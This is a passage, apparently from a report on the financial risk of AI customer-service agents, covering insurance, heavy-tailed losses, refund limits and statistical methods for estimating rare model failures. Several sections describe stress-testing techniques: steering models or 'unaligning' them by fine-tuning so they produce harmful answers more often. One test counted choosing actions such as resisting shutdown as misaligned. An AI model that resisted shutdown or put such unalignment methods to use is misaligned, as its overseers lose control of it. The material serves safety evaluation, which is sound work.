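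The cause can even be outside the company. If a vendor's update makes its agent misread return deadlines, every client with a similar return policy has the same problem on the same day. This matters to insurers, who rely on their policyholders not all having losses at once.

### What insurers cover and exclude

A company can pass some of these losses on to an insurer. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London began offering cover for AI errors through the start-up Armilla. The cover pays for court claims by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product, PYMNTS reports. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for AI model errors with limits of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. At agent B's cost of $50,000 per severe failure, $50 million would cover 1,000 severe failures.

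Most companies with AI-related cover have it only by default, through older policies that neither include nor exclude such losses. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are "silent" in this sense. A company may not know whether such a policy would pay for a chatbot's false promise until someone makes a claim.

Insurers have begun to write exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk business that drafts standard forms for US insurers, published three optional ones for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) summarises what they remove from general liability policies:

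| Form | What it excludes if generative AI caused it |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can "create content or responses". Nearly every current service agent fits that definition.

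These three forms probably matter little for a wrong answer about a refund, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. The passenger in the Air Canada case lost only money. Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services, fits such claims better. The law firm Fenwick notes that the version for technology companies could cover liability for software errors.

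But exclusions are appearing there too. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions policies and for policies that protect company directors, Insurance Journal reports. It applies to any content or communication created with AI. Another insurer, Hamilton Select, excludes professional liability claims that involve the insured's use of generative AI in any way, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. A company with either clause might have to pay for losses from its agent's false promises itself.

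It is not yet clear how widely insurers use these exclusions. A Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG and Chubb have the option to use them, Hindustan Times reports, while Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called AI exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

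Insurance premiums are so far only weak evidence of what AI errors cost. Insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, so they face the same sample-size problem as the company. A policy limit also caps an insurer's losses even if its estimate of the failure rate is badly wrong. Lawsuit counts do not help much either. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but the largest groups it lists concern patents, copyright and privacy, not wrong answers to customers.

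### Heavy-tailed losses

The $50,000 in the example is an average. Real severe failures could cost anything from a few thousand dollars to many millions, and a handful of the largest may account for much of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x dollars is

(m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α, the Pareto index, determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. With an index of 1.2, losses above $2 million are 2.3 times rarer than losses above $1 million. The costliest 1% of losses make up 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total:

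| Pareto index | Share of the total from the costliest 1% | Average loss compared with the median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 66% | 5.9 times |
| 1.2 | 46% | 3.4 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 10% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 5% | 1.2 times |

If agent B's severe failures follow this distribution with an index of 1.2 and still average $50,000, half of them cost less than $15,000. The most expensive 1% cost at least $387,000 each and $2.3 million on average.

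Past losses are then a poor guide to the average. B produces ten severe failures in a million conversations, and there is a 90% chance that none of them is among the costliest 1%. Without that 1%, the expected cost per failure is only about $27,000. A company that calculates its expected loss from its own records will therefore usually underestimate it, even if those records include every severe failure.

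The index of 1.2 is only an illustration. Nobody can estimate the real one from six public cases, most of which have no known total cost. Raising the index from 1.1 to 1.5 cuts the costliest 1%'s share of total losses from two thirds to about a fifth. At 1 or below, the average loss is infinite, so the expected loss has no meaning. In practice a company can lose no more than it owns, so the average is finite, but it then depends on how large the worst loss could be.

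### Expected shortfall

A company can know its expected loss and still not know how bad a bad year could be. Expected shortfall measures this by averaging the losses in the worst cases, for example in the worst 5% of years. The more familiar value at risk gives only the threshold at which those worst years begin, so it ignores how far losses go beyond it.

Consider a company with a million conversations a year. Agent B's severe failures might occur independently, or they might come in batches of 100 with a shared cause, about one batch every ten years. The table assumes that each severe failure costs exactly $50,000:

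| | Expected loss a year | Chance of a year without severe failures | Expected shortfall (worst 5% of years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | $100,000 | 100% | $101,000 |
| Agent B, independent failures | $520,000 | practically 0% | $874,000 |
| Agent B, batches of 100 | $520,000 | 90% | $5.5 million |

Both versions of agent B have the same expected loss, but the expected shortfall is six times as high when failures come in batches. In nine years out of ten, a company whose failures come in batches would lose only $20,000 and could easily believe that B was the cheaper agent. Heavy-tailed costs would raise the expected shortfall of both versions further.

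Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate than expected loss, because it depends on very bad years that a company will see, on average, only once in 20. The company therefore has to assume how often shared faults occur, how many customers they reach and what each one costs. Estimating the shortfall under several sets of assumptions is more informative than producing a single precise figure.

### Human staff, savings and hard limits

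The fair comparison for agent B is with the people who would otherwise handle the same requests, not with a flawless agent. A company that rejects B may have to give the conversations back to employees, who can also make rare, costly errors, such as sending a refund to the wrong account or promising something the company does not owe. If employees make a $50,000 error once in 50,000 conversations, they cause 20 such errors in a million conversations, twice as many as B.

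Few companies are likely to know their employees' rate of severe failures either. To show that it is below one in 50,000, a company would have to check about 150,000 conversations and find no severe failures. Employees' errors may also be less likely than an AI agent's to share a cause. An employee who misunderstands a policy misinforms only the customers he serves, whereas an AI agent can misinform everyone who asks about it. An error in the staff handbook would reduce this difference by misleading many employees at once, although some experienced ones might notice it.

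Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews their work before it takes effect. A customer-service chatbot usually has no such reviewer. They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably in the remaining cases may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own.

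Savings are often a stronger argument for the agent. Agent B's expected loss of $520,000 per million conversations is only 52 cents per conversation. If a conversation costs $5 with an employee and 50 cents with the agent, the agent saves $4.5 million per million conversations, almost nine times its expected loss. Severe failures would have to cost about $448,000 each on average to cancel the saving, even if employees never caused any.

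A large saving also reduces the amount of testing the company needs. If severe failures cost $50,000 on average, the company needs about 33,000 conversations without one to show with 95% confidence that they cost less than a saving of $4.50 per conversation. That is far fewer than the 1.9 million needed to justify choosing B over A. The argument weakens if losses are heavy-tailed, because nobody can then be confident that $50,000 is the right average.

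The savings also build up gradually, while the losses may come all at once. A company with $3 million in the bank might not survive a batch of failures that costs $5 million, even if the agent would have paid for itself over 20 years. The company keeps the savings, but customers bear some of the losses, for example when a chatbot wrongly denies them a discount.

A hard limit on what the agent may grant avoids much of this uncertainty. If all of B's severe failures are excessive refunds, a refund tool that blocks any payment above $500 cuts their cost from $500,000 to at most $5,000 per million conversations. B then becomes cheaper than A without anyone having to prove how rare its severe failures are.

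Rabanser and colleagues mention a typical rule that an agent must not process refunds above $500 without a supervisor. If the company writes this rule only into the agent's instructions, the agent may break it, so the limit has to be in the program code. The company also needs to limit total refunds. If customers discover a phrase that always produces a $500 refund, a thousand of them can take $500,000 in an afternoon. A ceiling of $10,000 a day would limit wrongful refunds to $3.65 million a year, even if every refund is wrong.

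Limits also cost money. If 2% of conversations involve a legitimate refund above $500 and it costs $5 to have an employee handle each one, the limit adds $100,000 in costs per million conversations. That is about a fifth of the $495,000 it saves with agent B, but with an agent that never makes large errors, the limit would add this cost without saving anything.

Even with a limit on refunds, the agent can still promise $5,000 in writing, and the company may then have to honour it. A disclaimer may not help much because, according to Mondaq, it is only one of several facts a court considers when deciding whether the customer's trust was reasonable. The company can use a program to hold any message that offers more than a set amount until an employee has read it. This would catch "$5,000" but not "we will refund your whole trip", and it would not help with fines or with a dispute that the agent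 never passed on.

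## Estimating very rare failures by simulation

To calculate an expected loss, a company needs the probability of each kind of severe failure, but finding these failures by ordinary testing takes millions of conversations. Statisticians and physicists have long estimated small probabilities with far fewer runs, and researchers have recently adapted two of their methods to language models. In importance sampling, the tester samples from an altered system in which the failure is common, then weights each result to correct for the alteration. In splitting, the tester divides the path to failure into a series of more likely steps and spends most of the runs on conversations that have already completed some of them.

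### Importance sampling, step by step

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write p(y) for the probability that the agent produces the text y, and q(y) for the probability that an altered version of the agent produces the same text. The tester then does the following:

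1. Alter the agent so that the failure becomes common.
2. Run the altered agent N times and mark the failures.
3. Give each failure the weight p(y)/q(y).
4. Add up the weights and divide by N.

Suppose a failed answer has three tokens. The original agent gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the altered agent gives them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying each set gives p(y) = 0.01 and q(y) = 0.2, so this failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The altered agent writes this answer 20 times as often as the original, and the weight cancels this out. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any altered agent that can produce every failure the original can.

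Suppose a failure has a true probability of one in a million, and q raises it to 10%. If q makes every form of the failure more common by the same factor of 100,000, each failure has a weight of 0.00001. In 10,000 runs there are about 1,000 failures, and the estimate is 1,000 × 0.00001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The number of failures typically varies by about 30 from one test to the next, so the standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 billion runs for the same precision.

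Real weights are seldom equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that covers the general case:

(standard error / true probability)² = (1 − r + D) / (r × N)

Here r is the share of failures among the altered agent's runs, and D measures how unevenly q amplifies the different forms of the failure. D is zero when the weights are equal. If the failure has two equally likely forms and q produces one of them nine times as often as the other, D is 1.78 and the standard error in the example rises from 3% to 5.2%. The best possible q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original agent. Nobody can build it directly, because its formula contains the probability being estimated.

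### A stable estimate that is half the truth

Unevenness becomes dangerous when q does not make one form of the failure more common. Suppose an agent promises an excessive refund once in a million runs, half the time because it misreads a date and half because it misplaces a decimal point. The tester's altered agent misreads dates in 10% of runs but misplaces decimal points no more often than before. Each run with a misread date has a weight of 0.000005, so 10,000 runs give an estimate of about 0.5 in a million, half the true rate. The apparent standard error is again 3%, and repeating the test will almost always give about the same answer.

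The estimate is still correct on average, but only because about one test in 200 happens to include a misplaced decimal point. That run has a weight of 1, because q does not make this failure more common, and it alone raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The other 199 tests give half the true probability, and nothing in their results indicates a problem. If the form of failure that q missed made up 99% of failures, tests without an example of it would give a hundredth of the true probability.

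Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check, measuring how much the observed weights vary, cannot rule out missing failures, because those failures have no observed weights. A tester can build several altered agents in different ways and compare their estimates, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents would not all miss the same form of failure.

### Splitting a failure into steps

Splitting can be used on an unaltered agent. Suppose an agent can pay a refund to a stranger only after a series of smaller mistakes, such as opening the record of a customer with the same surname, overlooking the different address and then starting the payment. If there are six such steps, each with a probability of 0.1 once the previous ones have happened, the probability of the failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

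The tester starts 1,000 conversations, and about 100 of them complete the first of six steps toward the failure. The tester copies these 100 at that point and continues each one ten times, which gives 1,000 runs for the second step, then repeats this through the sixth. The estimate is the product of the six observed shares. Each share has a standard error of about 9.5% of its value, so the product's standard error is about 23% (9.5% times the square root of six). This method takes 6,000 partial conversations, while plain sampling would need about 18.5 million full ones for the same precision.

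The 23% applies under ideal conditions, when the runs in each stage are independent and start from a representative set of conversations. In practice, ten copies of a conversation share everything up to the point of copying. If only two of the 100 surviving conversations can still lead to the failure, the result depends heavily on those two having survived.

The tester also needs a score that measures how close an unfinished conversation is to failing. Some failures happen without warning. An agent that writes "$600" instead of "$60" goes from correct to wrong within a token or two, so there is no intermediate stage at which to split the conversation.

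### From single tokens to whole answers

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used very small models with one, two or four layers. They removed randomness from the model's choice of output and fed it random strings of tokens, so all the randomness came from the input. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as the next one. For each of eight kinds of input, they picked 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured using far more runs than they allowed the methods under test.

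Importance sampling gave better estimates than the alternative, which was to fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate it. ARC still sees a use for extrapolation when nobody can find an example of the failure, because importance sampling then returns zero. ARC also says the experiment was limited because the inputs were mostly gibberish and a company worried about one specific token could block it.

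Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers, keeping the request fixed while the model's random choices varied. They tested two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark. When the models always chose the most likely next token, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

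Angell and colleagues built the altered model by finding the difference between the original's average internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then adding a multiple of that difference while the model wrote. Blending the altered model's token probabilities with the original's helps keep the weights even. Switching back to the original after the first part of the answer also helps, because both models then assign the same probabilities to the remaining tokens, which therefore do not affect the weight. The researchers tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests and then used one altered model for all the requests.

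The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the reference values at that level are rough because they come from 10,000 plain runs, which contain one such failure on average. A single failure in 10,000 runs is compatible with true probabilities from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise. They left out requests for which plain sampling had found no failure, so the comparison does not test the rarest cases.

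Two smaller experiments are closer to customer service. They measured how often models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

An estimate for one wording may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. In one case, Llama's estimated failure probability rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. Customers also word the same request in many ways, so a very low estimate for one wording is little evidence that failures will be rare across the others.

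### Iterative Unalignment

Angell and colleagues needed examples of the failure to build their altered model. When nobody has seen the failure, Yang and colleagues train the altered model instead. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's parameters in small steps to strengthen a signal that tends to accompany the failure. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the method adjusts the penalty depending on how uneven the weights are.

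The signal can be broader than the failure. An agent can delete important data only by issuing a delete command, so making that command more likely also makes the failure more likely. For a service agent, the signal could be a call to the refund tool. Most of those refunds would be legitimate, and simulating them would only waste runs. A signal that leaves out one way the failure can happen does more harm, because runs of the altered model may then miss failures that happen that way.

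Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most of the events consisted of a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely, even at one in a billion. The model assigns the token a probability at each position, and adding these up over many ordinary texts gives the event's probability even if the token never appears.

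The table shows how many runs of GPT-2 Small it took for 95% of the estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The first row is an average over ten events in texts of 50 tokens. Each of the other rows covers a single event in texts of ten tokens.

| Event | Probability | Runs with plain sampling | Runs with the altered model | Cost advantage, including training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
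| One rare token | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in a given order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in a given order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None: 59 times as expensive |

In this setting, where results are easiest to verify, the method's advantage over plain sampling averaged more than 800-fold for single tokens rarer than one in 10 million, with training included. Each altered model took 38,400 training runs, so the method does worse than plain sampling when failures are fairly common.

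The advantage is 35 times in the second row, which is closest to a one-in-a-million failure. It also shrinks when an event can happen in more ways, as the third row shows. A promise that breaks company policy can take far more forms than three tokens in any order, so a company should not expect an advantage of 800 times. Errors were generally larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small.

With only 128 runs after training, 95% of the estimates for the 60 rarest GPT-2 events were on average within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Such estimates are imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-thousand event.

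### Weighted Ensemble and Rare Event Analysis

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting in which the original model writes every word. Suppose the model has begun 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001. At a checkpoint, ten look suspicious and 990 look ordinary. The tester copies the suspicious answers to make 500, keeps 500 of the ordinary ones, and has the model continue them all. Each group's total weight stays the same, so each suspicious answer now has a weight of 0.00002 (0.01 divided by 500) and each ordinary answer has a weight of 0.00198 (0.99 divided by 500). After several checkpoints, the tester estimates the failure rate by adding up the weights of the answers that failed.

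Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the answers, though a bad grouping makes it less precise. They tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 runs. With the best grouping, which used the model's internal activity early on and a toxicity score later, the method needed 2.16 times fewer runs than plain sampling. With the score alone it needed 2.6 times as many, and with random groups more than five times as many.

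The average of 40 estimates with the best grouping was 4% from the reference value, but this closeness is partly luck. The reference itself has a standard error of about 28%, because it is based on 13 toxic stories in about a million plain runs. A single estimate from 14,336 runs was typically off by more than the true value.

The experiments also included larger models, with reference rates for Llama-3.1-8B between 0.25% and 3.8%. Failures that common can be estimated by plain sampling, so the results do not show how the method would perform on one-in-a-million failures in a large model.

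One of their experiments measured how much less accurate an estimate becomes when q misses some failures. They first estimated the probability of stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples for lower thresholds. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 3% off at the original threshold but 58% too low at the lowest one, because its altered model rarely wrote the milder stories that now counted. The Weighted Ensemble estimates were 1% to 14% off. A company that lowers its definition of a severe promise from $500 to $100 would face the same problem, so it should draw new samples if it uses importance sampling.

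*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method borrowed from statistical physics. The method starts with a complete text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring texts that are more extreme on a chosen measure. Over many edits, this collects unusual texts that the original model could plausibly have written. The method repeats the process with weaker and stronger preferences for extreme texts and combines the results by importance sampling.

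The researchers, physicists at the University of Nottingham, studied how often a story-writing model with 8 million parameters wrote text that was very hard to read, or text to which it assigned an extremely high or low probability. They also examined the rare texts, and a company could do the same to learn what a failure looks like before trying to prevent it.

Small edits can have trouble reaching a failure that looks nothing like its neighbours. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their single-token events, it estimated moderately rare ones accurately but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more computing than their own method used. They were testing a rival to their own method, on events they had chosen.

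### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester who has a less safe version of the same model can estimate a rare failure rate by measuring the failure where it is common and extrapolating. Pernice and Aranguri did this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) with Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model, and a copy that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. They blended the two models' token probabilities in different proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line as the original model's share grew, and they extended that line to estimate the original model's rate.

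Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had never complied with in 100 runs and predicted which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Their method sorted the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. A company that needs a probability to calculate its expected loss cannot assume that the method estimates the rates themselves equally well.

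Extending a line over several powers of ten is risky. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% in one step, a straight line predicts a rate of one in a million after four more steps. If those four steps each reduce the rate only by a factor of five, the true rate is 16 times the prediction.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one graded batch for such a line. They compare a model before and after fine-tuning (additional training for a special purpose), then reverse the change until the failure is common. In their main example, Qwen3-8B had been fine-tuned to compare secret values safely, and the failure was a comparison whose timing could leak information. In one batch of 1,024 runs, the reversed model failed 124 times. These failures give the failure rate at that point, and their token probabilities give the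 slope of the line.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method can estimate failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 using up to about 1,000 graded runs, plus an ungraded search, which takes fewer resources, for the right amount of reversal. Measuring a rate that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

Reichherzer and colleagues also used the same batches for importance sampling, which was more accurate than extending the line for short expressions, where the failure had only one form. For longer pieces of code, the failure had several forms that the altered model did not always reproduce, and importance sampling was sometimes far off. Extending the line avoided these errors. Wrong promises to customers probably resemble the longer code more than the short expressions.

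### Scoring the estimates

The choice of score can change which method looks best. The commonly used squared relative error favours methods that underestimate. An estimate of zero gets an error score of 1, while one that is ten times too high gets 81. For an event with a probability of about one in 10 billion, Yang and colleagues found that their estimates were the worst of all those they compared. Yet squared relative error showed the largest improvement over plain sampling for that event, because most of the estimates were too low. They therefore measure errors in factors of ten and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

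Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse an underestimate is. For a true probability a and an estimate b, it is

∫ (t − a) / (t + ε)^α dt, taken from a to b.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When α is above about 1.5, an underestimate receives a larger penalty than an overestimate by the same factor. With α at 2 and ε at a hundredth of the true probability, the penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.0 for one ten times too low, and 95 for an estimate of zero.

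They compared methods on small models in the same setting as Wu and Hilton. Their method, a form of splitting that works on the model's internal values, did better than its strongest rival on two of three model sizes when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the rival could do better because it tended to overestimate. A company deciding whether it can afford a $50,000 failure would probably prefer overestimates, since an underestimate could lead it to launch an agent it should have held back.

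### What a service agent adds

The experiments above used single tokens, stories, short pieces of code or answers to one request. None covered a full support conversation, in which a customer replies, the agent uses tools and a company policy determines what counts as a failure.

Angell and colleagues describe an extension in which a language model plays the customer, though they leave testing it to future work. The simulated customer follows the same rules whether it talks to the original agent or the altered one, so its probabilities cancel out of the weight, which depends only on the agent's own messages. Tool results also cancel out, as long as the database gives the same answer to the same query.

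The result is then the probability that the agent fails with that simulated customer. Simulated customers made critical errors in 6% of *τ²-Bench*'s telecom conversations, so an estimated failure rate of one in a million could depend more on how the simulation behaves than on the agent.

Long conversations are harder because the weight is a product over every token the agent writes. Suppose the two versions of the agent typically differ by 10% in the probability they give each token, in either direction. If these differences are independent, 10,000 runs of 50 tokens give about as much information as 6,100 equally weighted runs. That number falls to about 67 at 500 tokens and to less than one at 1,000. The tester can avoid this by altering the agent only for the message in which the failure would happen, but then has to know which message that is.

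Tool calls matter more for splitting because a tester who copies a conversation halfway through also has to copy the database as it stood at that moment. Otherwise, one copy's refund will appear in another copy's records. All of these simulations have to run on a test system, since an altered agent that makes improper refunds in 10% of its runs must not have access to real accounts.

Detecting a policy-based failure also requires a grader, which can still raise false alarms when the tester uses an altered agent. In the example with 10,000 runs and 1,000 failures, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of correct conversations raises about nine false alarms. If q leaves correct conversations otherwise unchanged, each false alarm has a weight of about 1.1, compared with 0.00001 for a real failure. The nine false alarms then raise the estimate from one in a million to about one in 1,000. However,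 their large weights make them easy to find, so a reviewer can read the flagged conversations with the largest weights and discard the false ones.

The altered agent also makes it easier to measure how many failures the grader misses, because it produces plenty of them to check. A person who reads 300 of its conversations, chosen at random, will find about 30 failures and can count how many the grader caught.

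Many companies cannot use importance sampling at all, because they rent their language model from a provider that does not let them change its parameters or see all its token probabilities. What remains depends on the method:

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible with a rented model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues | Access to the model's parameters and token probabilities | Usually only for the provider |
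| Extrapolation, as in Pernice and Aranguri and Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | Usually only for the provider |
| Splitting, as in Liu and colleagues, with a score instead of internal activity | A way to copy and continue unfinished conversations | Yes |
| Repeated rewriting, as in Dorman and colleagues | A way to restart a conversation from an earlier point | In principle |

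A company with a rented model can still change the agent's instructions so that it fails more often, for example by telling it to be as generous as possible. Without token probabilities, the company cannot calculate weights, so it would learn what the failures look like but not how often they happen.

### One request at a time

Most of these methods keep the request the same and vary the model's output, so they measure how likely one conversation is to fail. This is most useful for chance failures. They cannot reveal a systematic failure, such as the expired-voucher fault, unless the tester happens to pick a request that triggers it.

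Iterative Unalignment needs 38,400 training runs per event, so the 3 million runs of a plain random test would cover fewer than 80 requests. If all requests shared one altered model, as in Angell and colleagues' study, the same 3 million runs would cover 3,000 requests with 1,000 runs each. The company would still have to extrapolate from those 3,000 to the requests it had not tested.

The methods are more practical after a failure has happened, because the failed conversation gives the tester the request and one form of the failure to start from. Suppose an agent promised one customer a refund the company did not owe, and 100 reruns of the conversation all went well. The failure was probably due to chance, but by the rule of three its probability could still be as high as 3%. If 40 customers a day make the same request, a probability of one in 1,000 means about 15 wrong promises a year,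 while one in a million means one in about 68 years. Importance sampling could distinguish these two probabilities with a few thousand runs if the company or its provider can build a suitable altered agent.

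## Forecasting the worst conversations from a small test set

A company that tests its agent on 1,000 requests and then handles a million will probably receive some that are far riskier than any in the test. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, published a method for estimating how much riskier the worst ones will be. They measure the failure probability of each test request, look at how fast it rises among the riskiest ones, and extend that trend to larger numbers of requests.

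The method uses failure probabilities, which an ordinary test discards. If 1,000 requests are run once each and all pass, an ordinary test records the same result for every request, but the failure probabilities show which ones came close to failing.

### From failure probabilities to a straight line

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the failure probability p of each test request.
2. Convert each p to the score −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier request.
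3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test requests that score at least as high, which in a test of 1,000 is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points, log(share) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of n requests.

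The logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so solving the line for the score gives

score of the worst request in n = −(log n + b) / a

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which tests the method independently, uses the same formula. Jones and colleagues print it with −b instead of +b, which does not follow from their previous line.

The double logarithm has a simple effect. The inner one measures how many powers of ten p lies below 1, and the outer one turns equal ratios into equal steps. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in requests therefore divides the number of powers of ten by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 fails once in a million runs (six powers of ten below 1) and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (four powers). The factor is 6/4 = 1.5, and the line continues like this:

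| Requests | Powers of ten below 1 | Failure probability of the worst request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. With the sign as printed, the formula would forecast 99% instead of 0.2% for 10,000 requests, so anyone who copies it should check it against a known point.

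A line through the ordinary logarithm of p would not work, because p would rise a hundredfold at every step, reach 100% at 100,000 requests and go far above 100% at a million.

### What extreme value theory contributes

The central limit theorem describes averages: under mild conditions, the average of many independent numbers follows a bell curve. Extreme value theory does the same for the largest of many independent numbers. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum approaches one of three types of distribution. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, distinguishes them by a single number, the tail index:

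- Zero (Gumbel type): very high values become rarer exponentially.
- Positive (Fréchet type): they become rarer more slowly, like the heavy-tailed losses in a Pareto distribution.
- Negative (Weibull type): there is a hard upper limit.

For the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to it. But the theory does not determine which type an agent's scores belong to, or how many requests a tester needs before the pattern appears. Scores that follow a bell curve also belong to the Gumbel type, but their line keeps bending downward, so a forecast from a small test tends to be too high.

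Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy. As developers train a language model for longer, its average prediction error falls along a power law. Picking the riskiest of n requests is a little like optimising for failure, so −log p might fall along a power law too. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but only tests can show whether it works.

### Three measures of risk

The same line gives forecasts of three different quantities:

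- Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n requests.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n requests runs once.

In the example, the worst-query risk for a million requests is 6.5%. This risk matters most when many people send the same request, for instance after someone posts it online, because about one attempt in 15 would then succeed. The behaviour frequency for a threshold of 10% is one request in 2.6 million. A high threshold such as 50% would pick out requests that routinely go wrong, which are close to systematic failures.

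Aggregate risk is the measure closest to a company's incident count. Averaging p over the whole line gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is 1.3% in 10,000 conversations, 12% in 100,000 and 74% in a million. A company with 50,000 conversations a day would expect about 24 severe failures a year.

Nearly all of this forecast depends on requests that the company has not tested. About nine in ten of the expected failures come from requests riskier than the one-in-1,000 level, where a test of 1,000 requests typically ends, and half come from the riskiest one in 22,000. If the true trend bends just beyond the one-in-1,000 level, the estimate of 24 failures a year could be far off even though the line fits the test results perfectly.

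### Tests on Claude models

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and used them to forecast results on separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They usually defined failure as the model producing one specific sentence containing dangerous information, because they could calculate the chance of that from the model's token probabilities without sampling any responses.

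In a second, less adversarial test, a language model wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions, and an answer counted as a failure if it chose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. Jones and colleagues warn that such answers may not match what a model does in open conversation.

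They compared their line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten into factors:

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
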